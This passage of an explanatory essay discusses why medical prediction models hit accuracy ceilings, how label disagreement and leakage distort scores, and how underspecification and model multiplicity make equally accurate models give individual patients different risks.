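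Gradient boosting, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, was the best model each time. Its AUC for predicting readmission was 0.669, close to the 0.667 an earlier study reported for the same data. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the poor result largely reflects what the hospitals recorded rather than a failure of the algorithm.

They may be right, but a gap of 0.0002 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ceiling estimate and the best score come from the same fitted model. If that model's probabilities are calibrated, the two numbers will agree whether or not the model has captured all the predictive information in the data. With logistic regression, a simpler method, the estimated ceiling on the readmission data was 0.6055 and the score was 0.6016, which would suggest that almost no improvement was possible. Gradient boosting then scored 0.6223 on the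 same records, above the estimated ceiling.

Ushio and colleagues prove that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of the ceiling. For example, a model that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated, but this method would use its probabilities to put the ceiling at chance. The readmission estimate was also still rising with more training data, from 0.6196 with three quarters of the data to 0.6225 with all of it, so Chowdhury and colleagues call it a lower bound.

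They also point to models with large gaps, in response to the objection that their method produces small ones automatically. A random forest had a gap of 0.086 on readmission, but its AUC of 0.665 was almost the same as gradient boosting's, so it ranked patients about as well. Most of its loss in balanced accuracy seems to come from a badly placed threshold between "yes" and "no", which has little to do with how much information the records hold.

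The telephone survey provides better evidence of a ceiling. The estimate had stopped rising by the time the model had half the data, and four very different algorithms gave estimates between 0.7435 and 0.7522. A true ceiling near 0.75 is believable, though all four algorithms could have missed the same pattern.

The choice of estimator can matter even more than this. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines a model that sorts text by emotion. The model's score ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on how the researchers estimated the ceiling, where 1 means that the model has reached it. Anyone who declares a clinical task "saturated" should therefore have estimated its ceiling with more than one method.

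### New measurements

A ceiling applies to a set of measurements, not to a disease, so it can rise if doctors measure something new. Using NHANES questionnaire answers such as age, income, smoking and self-rated health, Chowdhury and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.7110. Using body measurements and blood tests, excluding all tests of blood sugar, they estimated 0.7152. The difference was too small to matter, but combining the two sets raised the ceiling to 0.7623 because each contained information that the other lacked.

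A new measurement can't lower the ceiling on accuracy, since a model can be built without it, but it raises the ceiling only if it changes the best yes-or-no answer for some patients. Suppose a new blood test divides the same 1,000 stroke patients into 500 with a risk of 40% and 500 with no risk. The floor on squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.12, but the best answer for every patient is still "no stroke", so the ceiling on accuracy stays at 80%. A test that instead found 250 patients with a risk of 80% and 750 with none would raise it to 95%. The first test could still be valuable to a doctor who gives preventive treatment to anyone with a risk above 30%.

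Adding patients without adding measurements appears to help less. Chowdhury and colleagues also gathered published results for 104 clinical prediction tasks, many of which had AUCs of roughly 0.78 to 0.88. A study of 227,087 heart-surgery patients had an AUC of about 0.83, in the middle of that range. A dementia study of insurance claims from 117,895 people predicted only modestly well, while smaller studies with brain scans or memory-clinic data often exceeded 0.85. These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, and small studies are more likely to overstate accuracy.

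New measurements can be expensive. Rosenthal and Sabuncu suggest collecting data from wearable devices, genetic profiles of tumors, and information on patients' social circumstances and habits. They report that meteorologists would need sensors with about ten times the resolution to extend forecasts by three to five days. They expect similarly diminishing returns from better medical scanners.

A hospital with flawless records may still have to collect new measurements to predict an outcome accurately, so good data alone don't guarantee accuracy. They would if "good" meant containing everything that bears on the outcome, but no hospital has such data, and some of the information that bears on a future event doesn't exist yet.

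### When the experts disagree

The recorded outcomes so far have been facts, such as a death or a readmission. For many AI systems that read medical images, the recorded outcome is instead the opinion of experts. Experts often disagree, which limits the accuracy that a test can show.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, model the limit on accuracy as a weighted coin toss. If a share *q* of experts give the majority answer on a case, another expert from the same pool should match that answer with probability *q*. When three out of five experts agree, even a good doctor should score about 60%, and would have almost no chance of matching the majority on 80 or more of 100 such cases.

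The researchers checked this by testing three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had each labeled. The three had an average accuracy of 0.95 on images where all five labelers agreed and 0.63 where the labelers split three to two. The doctors were just as skilled on the second set of images, but its reference labels were little better than chance.

A weak model can also look as good as an expert if a hospital tests it only on images that labelers disagreed about. In one task, radiologists and two general-purpose AI models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, looked for medical devices on X-rays. They were scored by F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Where the labelers agreed, the radiologists scored 0.98 and both models scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the labelers split three to two, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models scored about 0.76.

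Developers often can't tell how much graders disagreed about the labels used to score a model. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging products. A single grader had labeled 17% of them, so disagreement couldn't be measured, and the number of graders was unknown for about a third. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that 94% accuracy against expert labels doesn't mean that a model matches clinical reality 94% of the time. Its example is bone marrow samples, which experts interpret differently often enough to change some diagnoses.

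A model can sometimes agree with experts more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue against a general ceiling in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. However, *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* describes agreement between its labelers as an upper limit on what its AI could achieve.

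Suppose two doctors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. A model that was always right would agree with each doctor 80% of the time. That is more often than the doctors agree with each other, but a test that used either doctor's answers as the key would still score the model at 80%, and nobody could tell from the score that it made no mistakes. A model can learn to outdo its labelers if their errors are random enough to cancel out over many cases, but it will learn any mistaken habit they share.

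### Scores that look too good

If most clinical tasks have a ceiling below 100%, a score close to 100% needs an explanation. Rosenthal and Sabuncu note that medical AI papers often report accuracies well above 90%, and argue that "greater predictive power should be viewed with greater skepticism". The task in a study may be easier than it is in practice, or the model may have learned quirks of one dataset. There may also be leakage, meaning that the model had information during training or testing that it would not have in use.

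In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used records of 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, 2.0% of which ended in death. Their models predicted death in the hospital from only the diagnostic codes that hospitals use for billing. On held-out patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.976, higher than that of published models that used much more of the record.

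Staff finalize these codes after the patient has left the hospital or died, so a doctor deciding on treatment doesn't have them yet. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. One model also used a code for a scratched cornea, perhaps because doctors record minor injuries only when a patient is stable. A model that relies on such codes can be useless even if every code is correct, and auditing the entries for errors would not reveal the problem.

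Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 often-cited prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current hospital stay, 37 included diagnostic codes from the same stay, although the documentation for both databases warns against it.

Other leaks are harder to spot and usually inflate scores less. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured several of them across 2,047 datasets. Choosing among versions of a model by their test-set scores raised the AUC by an average of 0.040, while preparing the data with averages that included the test patients made almost no difference. In *bioLeak*'s (2026) simulations, letting the same patients appear in both training and test data added 0.089 to a true average of 0.75. Because a result inflated by that much still looks plausible, checking only near-perfect scores would miss many of these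 leaks.

A high score does not prove that something is wrong. Rosenthal and Sabuncu's rule works best when it takes account of the task. An AUC of 0.97 for finding a large fracture on a clear X-ray would be unsurprising, because the fracture is visible in the image. If a model reached the same AUC when predicting at admission which patients will die in the hospital, the developer should check when each variable entered the record.

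### Knowing the error rate in advance

A model's error rate can be predictable even when the ceiling on its accuracy is low. In the example with evenly spread risks, the perfect model is right only 75% of the time. Its answer "yes" will be wrong for 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 90%, and for 45% of those with a predicted risk of 55%. A hospital can calculate these error rates, and the overall rate of 25%, from the predicted risks alone, before any outcomes occur.

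The squared error is just as easy to predict. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2023) shows that, for a calibrated model, it equals *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of the predicted risks, where *m* is their average. Here that is 1/4 − 1/12, which again gives the floor of 1/6.

The hospital can't foresee which patients the model will get wrong. *Q*, the measure of unpredictability introduced earlier, reflects this. A forecaster who knows only that the model is right 75% of the time has an average penalty of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. One who also sees each patient's predicted risk can lower it to 1/6, or about 0.17. Irreducible uncertainty prevents any further improvement without new measurements, and a real model's risk estimate for one patient is also uncertain.

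For many purposes, though, the error rate is what matters. Suppose a readmission model has an AUC of only 0.67 but is calibrated for the patients a hospital is about to discharge. If the next 1,000 have an average predicted risk of 11.4%, the hospital should expect about 114 of them back within 30 days. If one patient's return doesn't affect another's, the number will fall between 94 and 134 about 95% of the time. That range is narrow enough to decide how many nurses to assign to follow-up calls.

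## Why equally accurate models can behave differently

Chance plays a part in training, which weakens the second premise of the argument from good data, that training on the data fixes how a model behaves. A neural network starts with random values for its internal numbers, called weights, and usually goes through the training patients in random order. Both depend on an arbitrary number called the random seed, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce two different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such models often aren't interchangeable, even when their scores on a held-out test are almost equal.

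### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia from two yes-or-no facts about a chest X-ray: whether it shows a cloudy patch in the lung (*A*) and whether staff took it with a portable machine at the bedside (*B*). Because of how this hospital works, *A* and *B* are either both true or both false for every patient in the data. Of the patients for whom both are true, 90% have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others.

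A model that answers "yes" whenever there is a patch will be right for 90% of patients, and so will a model that answers "yes" whenever the machine was portable. A held-out test can't distinguish them, and neither could records of a million more patients from the same hospital. If another hospital uses portable machines for a random half of its patients, the patch model will still be right 90% of the time there, but the machine model will be right only 50% of the time.

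A logistic regression illustrates how chance determines which of these models results from training. It computes *z* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B* + *c* and gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). To match the observed 10% and 90%, it needs *c* = −ln 9 ≈ −2.20 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.39. The data don't determine how the 4.39 is divided between the two weights. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in small steps proportional to the prediction error times that weight's input. Since *A* and *B* are equal for every training patient, both weights always change by the same amount, and their difference stays at its random starting value.

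If *w*₁ − *w*₂ starts at 4, training ends with weights of 4.20 for the patch and 0.20 for the machine. The model then predicts a risk of 88% for a new patient with a patch on an ordinary X-ray. If the difference starts at −4, the weights are swapped and the model predicts a risk of 12% for the same patient, even if the data are flawless in both cases.

For the general definition, let *F* be the set of models a training procedure could return, and let *R*(*f*) be the average error of a model *f* on the population that supplied the training data. For some small tolerance *ε*, the nearly best models are

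*F*\* = { *f* in *F* : *R*(*f*) ≤ lowest possible *R* + *ε* }

D'Amour and colleagues call the procedure underspecified if *F*\* contains many models. Training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily, which is a problem when they behave differently on other populations. A held-out test estimates *R*(*f*), so it can show that a model belongs to *F*\* but not which member it is. As Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding*, held-out scores therefore cannot identify the model that will work best elsewhere without further assumptions.

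The second premise is therefore false as stated. A weaker version is true, because data that included some patients for whom *A* and *B* disagree would determine the weights. But a dataset can be complete, correct and very large without including any such patients.

### Epidemics and genes

D'Amour and colleagues show the same effect in a standard model of epidemics, with a transmission rate *β* and an average infectious period of *D* days. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so researchers can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A disease with *β* = 0.35 and *D* = 4 grows at 0.10 a day, and so does one with *β* = 0.20 and *D* = 10. Yet each infected person initially infects an average of 1.4 others with the first disease and 2.0 with the second. The researchers generated their case counts from the model, so the data had no errors and the model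 was exactly right. Two fits that matched the early cases equally well still predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

Genetic risk scores are a real example. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so a score usually includes one variant from each such cluster to stand in for the rest. To predict pressure inside the eye, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores from 129 clusters, choosing different variants each time, and fitted them to data from 82,309 British people.

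The scores performed about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied far more among 14,898 people whose genes placed them outside that group. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so a developer who picked the best score for British people would have learned almost nothing about which one to use for the other group. The scores were simple linear models, so the problem isn't confined to neural networks.

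### Eyes, skin and kidneys

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten neural networks on retinal photographs from the United States and India to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the researchers tested the networks on photographs from a fifth.

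The ten AUCs varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because the fifth camera supplied only 287 test cases, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. A comparison that allowed for the sample sizes gave a p-value of 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get quite different risk estimates depending on which of the two models it received.

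The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten models that classified skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but they differed more from one another on patients with skin types II and IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin by how it reacts to sunlight. Some of the models would therefore look fairer than others in an audit. To see how much of this variation was sampling noise, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin types among the test images many times. Shuffling often produced as much variation as they had observed for type II (p = 0.29), but rarely did so for type IV (p = 0.03). Because they tested four skin types, at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance about 11% of the time. They describe these results as exploratory.

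The largest experiment used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every six hours, the models estimated each patient's risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the next 48 hours. The 15 models used three network designs, with five random seeds for each.

Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning with a broad panel of other tests, while patients the staff are worried about have extra measurements later in the day, often with a smaller panel. Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours, but because of this routine, the rate among patients who have just had a creatinine test is 5% to 6% before noon and about 9% after. A model can therefore use the time of a test to help predict kidney injury, even though the pattern comes from the hospital's routine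 rather than the patient's kidneys.

The researchers shifted the time of day in the test records, then also removed blood tests outside a basic panel. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, scaled so that 100 is perfect. The scores below are for midnight to 6 a.m. The last column covers the five models that used a design called LSTM and differed only in their seed.

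| Test records | Scores of all 15 models | Gap between best and worst | Gap among the five LSTM models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.42 to 35.63 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| Time of day shifted | 33.52 to 35.16 | 1.64 | 0.34 |
| Time shifted and blood tests removed | 32.29 to 34.25 | 1.96 | 0.53 |

The gaps grew, but not by much, and for one of the other two designs the gap between seeds shrank slightly. The differences were clearer in the individual decisions. D'Amour and colleagues tested two LSTM models that differed only in their seed, using early-morning measurements relabelled as evening ones and only the basic blood tests. One model withdrew 1,700 of its alerts and the other 1,663, but only 646 of these were common to both. The models also raised 396 and 499 new alerts, with 76 in common.

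These counts are of patients at particular times, so the same patient can be counted more than once. The changes affected less than 1% of early-morning creatinine measurements. Still, a hospital that rescheduled its blood tests could lose hundreds of alerts, and the seed would largely determine which patients lost them.

These experiments probably understate the problem, because they vary few of the arbitrary choices in training. For example, developers also choose the size of the training steps and how many patient records to process at once.

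Even ordinary test scores depend somewhat on the seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from medical imaging models trained with several seeds. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, and they took 0.01 as typical. If two methods each vary that much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.014. When one method leads by one percentage point, there is then still about a 24% chance that the other is actually better, however many patients are in the test. These test sets had fewer than 200 cases each, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation in larger ones, except perhaps within subgroups.

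Manufacturers know about the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in PET* (Sitek, Ahn and colleagues, 2021), co-written by employees of GE, Canon and Philips, says that it is difficult during development to tell which of several equally good models will work in practice.

### When the misleading cue improves the score

Underspecification is easy to confuse with shortcut learning, in which a model uses a cue that improves its test score but fails elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on ink. Surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors thought were cancerous, so the ink indicated a doctor's conclusion, which may have been based on information that wasn't in the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would have had a lower test score. But a clinic would use the model to help reach that conclusion, before anyone had drawn on the skin.

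Hospital markers on X-rays can have the same effect. Suppose a developer pools X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats much sicker patients, and each hospital prints its own code in the corner of the image. A model can use the code to improve its predictions for both hospitals, but at a third hospital the code is useless or misleading.

The remedies differ because well-behaved models can be inside or outside *F*\*. In the pneumonia example, *F*\* contains a model that ignores the machine, so if the developer removes *B* from the inputs, the best remaining model is still right 90% of the time.

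If doctors instead order portable X-rays for patients they have already found to be very ill, the machine adds information, and a model that uses both inputs might be right 94% of the time. Every model in *F*\* then uses the machine, so no choice of seed avoids the problem. Removing *B* lowers accuracy on the held-out test by four points, which the developer has to accept to get better performance at other hospitals. A buyer who compared the two versions only by their held-out scores would pick the wrong one.

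Retraining a model with several seeds can help to distinguish a shortcut of this kind from underspecification. The retrained models should all fail in much the same way if the problem is the shortcut, and in different ways if it is underspecification. The kidney models showed both patterns. All 15 got worse when the researchers altered the records, but the patients whose decisions changed differed between models.

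Some evidence suggests that constraining a model doesn't always lower its performance. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time of day, it scored no lower than the models that had it. However, this was a single preliminary run, and the time could still be recovered from the model's internal numbers with 85% accuracy, presumably because other inputs also vary with the hospital's routine. A model may therefore still have access to a cue after its column is deleted from the data.

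### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

These experiments are old and used small models, so their results may not apply to newer ones. Developers now often start with a foundation model, which has already learned general patterns from a huge collection of data, and then adapt it to a medical task (fine-tuning). If that collection is varied enough, it will include cases where inputs that always agree in one hospital's data disagree.

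In 2020, pretraining did not stop equally accurate models from behaving differently. The retinal and skin models had been pretrained on everyday photographs. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of a much larger image classifier from the same pretrained starting point. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 percentage points on photographs with altered contrast.

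Pathology, the study of diseased tissue, is a good field for testing newer models. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way, which gives its slides a recognizable look unrelated to disease. A pathology foundation model converts a small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, and a simpler program uses the list to make a diagnosis.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches, covering five types of cancer and five medical centers. For every patch, they found the 50 others whose lists of numbers were most similar, and calculated

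robustness index = (number of neighbors with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbors from the same center)

Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the numbers produced by another model, Phikon-v2, could identify the center with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

Encoding the hospital does no harm if the model's diagnosis doesn't depend on it. So de Jong and colleagues also examined wrong diagnoses, using a program that classifies each patch by its nearest neighbors. If the hospital made no difference, about 20% of the neighbors responsible for an error would come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, the figure was more than 95% among the closest neighbors.

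A larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, followed in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, it covered 20 models and about 100,000 patches from 34 centers. The hospital a patch came from could be identified with 88% to 98% accuracy, and every model had robustness deficits. One model confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

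The objection is partly right, though. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data, from the same research. Variety in the data probably matters more than the size of the model. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology models with older networks and found that robustness stopped improving beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. On images chosen to be unlike the training images, the better foundation models lost an average of about 0.07 in AUC, while some older or smaller models lost up to 0.36.

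A small amount of the right variety in training data may help considerably. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumors, found that several foundation models coped well with new stains and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Those slides serve the same purpose as a few patients for whom the patch and the machine point to different answers.

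Further training can also remove much of the hospital's signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models this training and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. These scores use a newer version of the index and aren't comparable with scores on the original. Before the training, Phikon-v2's numbers for patches from lymph node samples clustered by hospital. Afterward, they clustered by whether the tissue contained cancer, even though the five hospitals in that test had supplied no images for the extra training.

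The researchers, who work for a company that develops such models, also advertise a 43% gain in performance. That figure is based on rankings, and the underlying scores rose much less, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks. Still, the scores generally didn't fall, which suggests that much of the dependence on the hospital was avoidable, as one would expect if underspecification was a large part of the problem.

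These pathology studies compare different published models, so they don't show how much the pretraining seed matters. Measuring that requires pretraining the same model many times, which is expensive. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) did this outside medicine, with 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. After fine-tuning on the same task, most did well on familiar kinds of data, with a median accuracy of 0.89, but only some did well on unfamiliar data. Neither their pretraining error nor their accuracy on familiar data revealed which ones would. In a check with seven of the pretrained models, changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

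This may explain a more reassuring result for chest X-rays. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of four pretrained models with three new seeds. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.001 or less for two of them and 0.014 for the most sensitive. But only the fine-tuning seeds varied, so the results don't show what effect a different pretraining run would have. If the pretraining seed matters as much in medicine, every product built on the same foundation model may inherit the same weaknesses, and a hospital that bought two such products to check each other could miss errors that both make.

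## Why good average performance does not settle the prediction for one patient

Two models with the same test score can give the same patient very different risk estimates. This is a problem for the third premise of the argument from good data, that good average performance establishes how useful a model's output is for a single patient. A hospital planning its staffing can tolerate errors about individuals because, in a calibrated model, they largely cancel out over hundreds of patients. But when a woman uses her own estimate to decide whether to have an operation, other patients' errors can't offset an error in hers.

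### One patient, many groups

In the earlier example, a blood test splits 1,000 stroke patients with a risk of 20% into 500 at 40% and 500 at zero. For a patient in the first group, the predicted risk doubles although nothing in her body has changed. The 20% is still correct for the 1,000 patients as a group. A model that uses the test and one that doesn't can both be perfectly calibrated and still give different risks for every one of the 1,000 patients.

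A patient's estimated risk depends on which group she is compared with, which philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem. She belongs to countless groups, such as people of her age, or people of her age who smoke, and each group has its own risk. Narrower groups match her more closely but contain fewer past patients to learn from. A group defined by everything about her contains only her, and she will either have a stroke or not. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. A predicted risk describes the group of people who have the same values for the variables in the model.

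The choice of group can affect millions of people. Doctors in England have used the QRISK2 model to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, and guidelines recommended considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when that risk was 10% or more. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the model from the records of 3.9 million patients. They then added information in steps, including other illnesses, the calendar year and the region, and finally used better estimates of missing test results.

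Women whose predicted risk was 9% to 10% in the first version of the model mostly had risks between 4.4% and 16.3% in the last version. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87. Accounting for the calendar year made the most difference, because rates of heart disease and stroke had been declining by about 4% a year. A woman assessed in 2016 belongs both to the group of similar women since 1998 and to the group of similar women in 2016, whose risk is lower. The first version put 6.7 million people in England at a risk of 10% or more, and the last version would have moved 3.8 million of them below that threshold.

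The more recent group is probably the better choice here, so part of the spread reflects a correctable flaw in the first version. But the flaw didn't show up in either the ranking measure or the confidence interval. For women with a predicted risk of 9% to 10%, the first version's average 95% confidence interval ran only from 9.1% to 9.9%.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

That interval was so narrow because it covered only one of the three kinds of uncertainty that Barreñada and colleagues distinguish:

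- **Estimation uncertainty** comes from having a limited number of training patients. Another sample of the same size from the same population would have produced a slightly different model.
- **Model uncertainty** comes from not knowing the best way to build the model, including which algorithm and which predictors to use.
- **Applicability uncertainty** comes from differences between settings. Hospitals may measure or define the same thing differently, and their patients may differ.

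All three concern what the risk is for patients with given characteristics, and they come on top of irreducible uncertainty.

Confidence intervals usually measure only estimation uncertainty. This kind of uncertainty also shrinks most reliably as a dataset grows, so a developer with a very large dataset can report a precise risk for every patient without showing the other two kinds. A reader normally sees only the finished model, not the others that the same team could reasonably have built.

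### What 59,400 models predicted for 100 women

To see the hidden part, Barreñada and colleagues built the other models too. They used data on women who had surgery for an ovarian tumor, and set aside 100 patients from Leuven, Belgium, as a fixed test set. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, the tumor's size, how much of it was solid, the blood marker CA125, and two other ultrasound features.

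The researchers varied this recipe in 33 ways, for example by changing the algorithm or dividing age into bands. They combined these with six ways of defining tumor size and handling missing CA125 results, and with three choices of training hospital (Leuven, Rome or Malmö), which gave 594 recipes. They used each recipe to train models on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models, and repeated this with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients.

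Every woman in the test set therefore received 59,400 predicted risks for each sample size. For each woman, the researchers measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of these predictions and counted how many models put her on the minority side of the 10% threshold for more extensive surgery. The table gives averages over the 100 women. Its rows are only roughly comparable because they are based on different numbers of models.

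| What varied | 95% range, 400 training patients | 95% range, 10,000 training patients | Models disagreeing with the majority decision, 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random sample (preferred model) | 22 points | 4 points | 1% |
| Only the way of building the model | 22 points | 18 points | 5% |
| Only definitions and missing data (logistic regression) | 11 points | 9 points | 4% |
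| Only the hospital (logistic regression) | 15 points | 11 points | 8% |
| Everything | 46 points | 39 points | 11% |

With 25 times as many patients, estimation uncertainty nearly vanished, but the total range fell only from 46 to 39 percentage points. For one woman, the range covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%. The average AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93 throughout, so a hospital could not have detected the problem from that average.

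The choice of training hospital changed decisions more often than one might expect from its effect on the predicted risks. Each of the three models was outvoted by the other two for an average of 8% of the women, and only one model can be outvoted at a time, so the models disagreed about roughly a quarter of the women. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the share of training patients with malignant tumors differed between hospitals, at 37% in Leuven, 23% in Malmö and 50% in Rome.

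The 39-point figure comes from synthetic data. The three hospitals supplied only about 3,200 training patients, so the researchers used software to generate larger datasets with similar patterns. When they repeated the analysis with 400 real patients per sample, the range was again 46 points, but nobody has checked the result for 10,000 patients with real data. The study also covers only one disease with a common outcome, and ranges tend to be narrower when the outcome is rare.

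A more serious objection is that the 59,400 models weren't equally good. With 10,000 training patients, their AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Some models used practices that statisticians discourage, such as reducing age to "above or below the median". Some filled in a missing CA125 result with the typical value for patients with the same outcome. A doctor can't do that for a new patient, whose outcome isn't yet known, and it may explain the AUCs near 0.98.

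Barreñada and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the uncertainty, because they used the same six predictors in every model. Among models that a careful statistician would accept, though, the range may well be narrower than 39 points, but it is unlikely to be as narrow as 4. Changing only the details of the regression, with the hospital and the definitions fixed, gave an average range of 11 points.

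### Evidence from other diseases

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and much larger study, found similar disagreement among 19 prediction techniques applied to the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 English general practices. The techniques ranked patients about equally well, scoring around 0.87 on a measure similar to the AUC. But for patients with a risk of about 10% according to QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, a random forest predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2% and a neural network predicted risks of 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 put above 7.5%, 57.8% would have fallen below that threshold with another model.

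Both ranges lie below 10%, which suggests a bias. Many patients moved away or died within the ten years, and several of the models counted them as healthy throughout. Those models therefore underestimated everyone's risk, and much of the 57.8% must come from this error. But the error can't explain why a single random forest gave a threefold range of risks to patients whom QRISK3 rated the same. When Li and colleagues excluded patients with incomplete follow-up, the predicted risks changed but the disagreement remained.

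When a training procedure is underspecified, chance decides which of many equally accurate models it returns. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained several models 100 times on simulated data with 500 patients. All were right for 72% to 74% of test patients. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, retraining on new samples changed a logistic regression's prediction over a range of 26 percentage points and a neural network's over a range of 49. Changing only the random seed changed the neural network's prediction over a range of 14 points. The seed's effect was less than a third as large as the sample's in this experiment, although Miller and Blume call the two comparable.

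Neural networks that predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from a large trial, disagreed most about high-risk patients. Most of these patients' predicted risks were far above the 7% threshold for action. A patient whose predicted risk is 30% in one model and 50% in another would get the same treatment under either model, so large differences in predicted risk don't always change the treatment decision.

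How often decisions change varies widely between tasks. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, making 50 copies of each design that differed only in the starting values of the last layer. The copies of one design disagreed on 1.2% of blood cell images, while the copies of another disagreed on half of the breast ultrasounds, for which there were only 546 training images. A larger network that was more accurate on ultrasounds was also more consistent, so better models can reduce this disagreement.

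*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) provides similar counter-evidence from outside medicine. It examined a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, and found that many similarly accurate models did not necessarily disagree severely about individuals. A hospital can't assume either result, so it has to ask the developer to retrain the model and count the patients whose decision changes.

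### Is a decision justified if another model would reverse it?

Suppose two models would benefit a hospital's patients equally on average, but one recommends extensive surgery for a particular woman and the other does not. She is recommended surgery because the hospital happens to own the first model.

Lockfisch and colleagues argue that her treatment then depends on an arbitrary choice rather than on anything about her. They accept that arbitrary decisions aren't always wrong, but they think that in medicine patients have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment and to informed consent. A patient can't meaningfully consent to a decision whose basis would change with another equally valid model. Miller and Blume similarly object to a patient's treatment depending on how a computer initialized a model.

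Barreñada and colleagues, who documented the largest disagreements, reject this conclusion. They argue that benefit at the population level "is sufficient to warrant the use of a decision strategy based on a model". If women in hospitals that use the model do better on average, it would be strange to withdraw it because another model would have helped a somewhat different set of women. Decisions made without a model can also be arbitrary, since they may depend on which doctor is on duty. Radiologists often split three to two over the same X-ray.

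The population argument seems right about whether a hospital should use a model. A woman who doesn't yet know her result has good reason to prefer the hospital with better average outcomes. But the argument applies only to a model shown to be beneficial, and a high AUC doesn't show that. Even with 10,000 training patients, some of Barreñada and colleagues' models were less useful than giving every woman the extensive operation.

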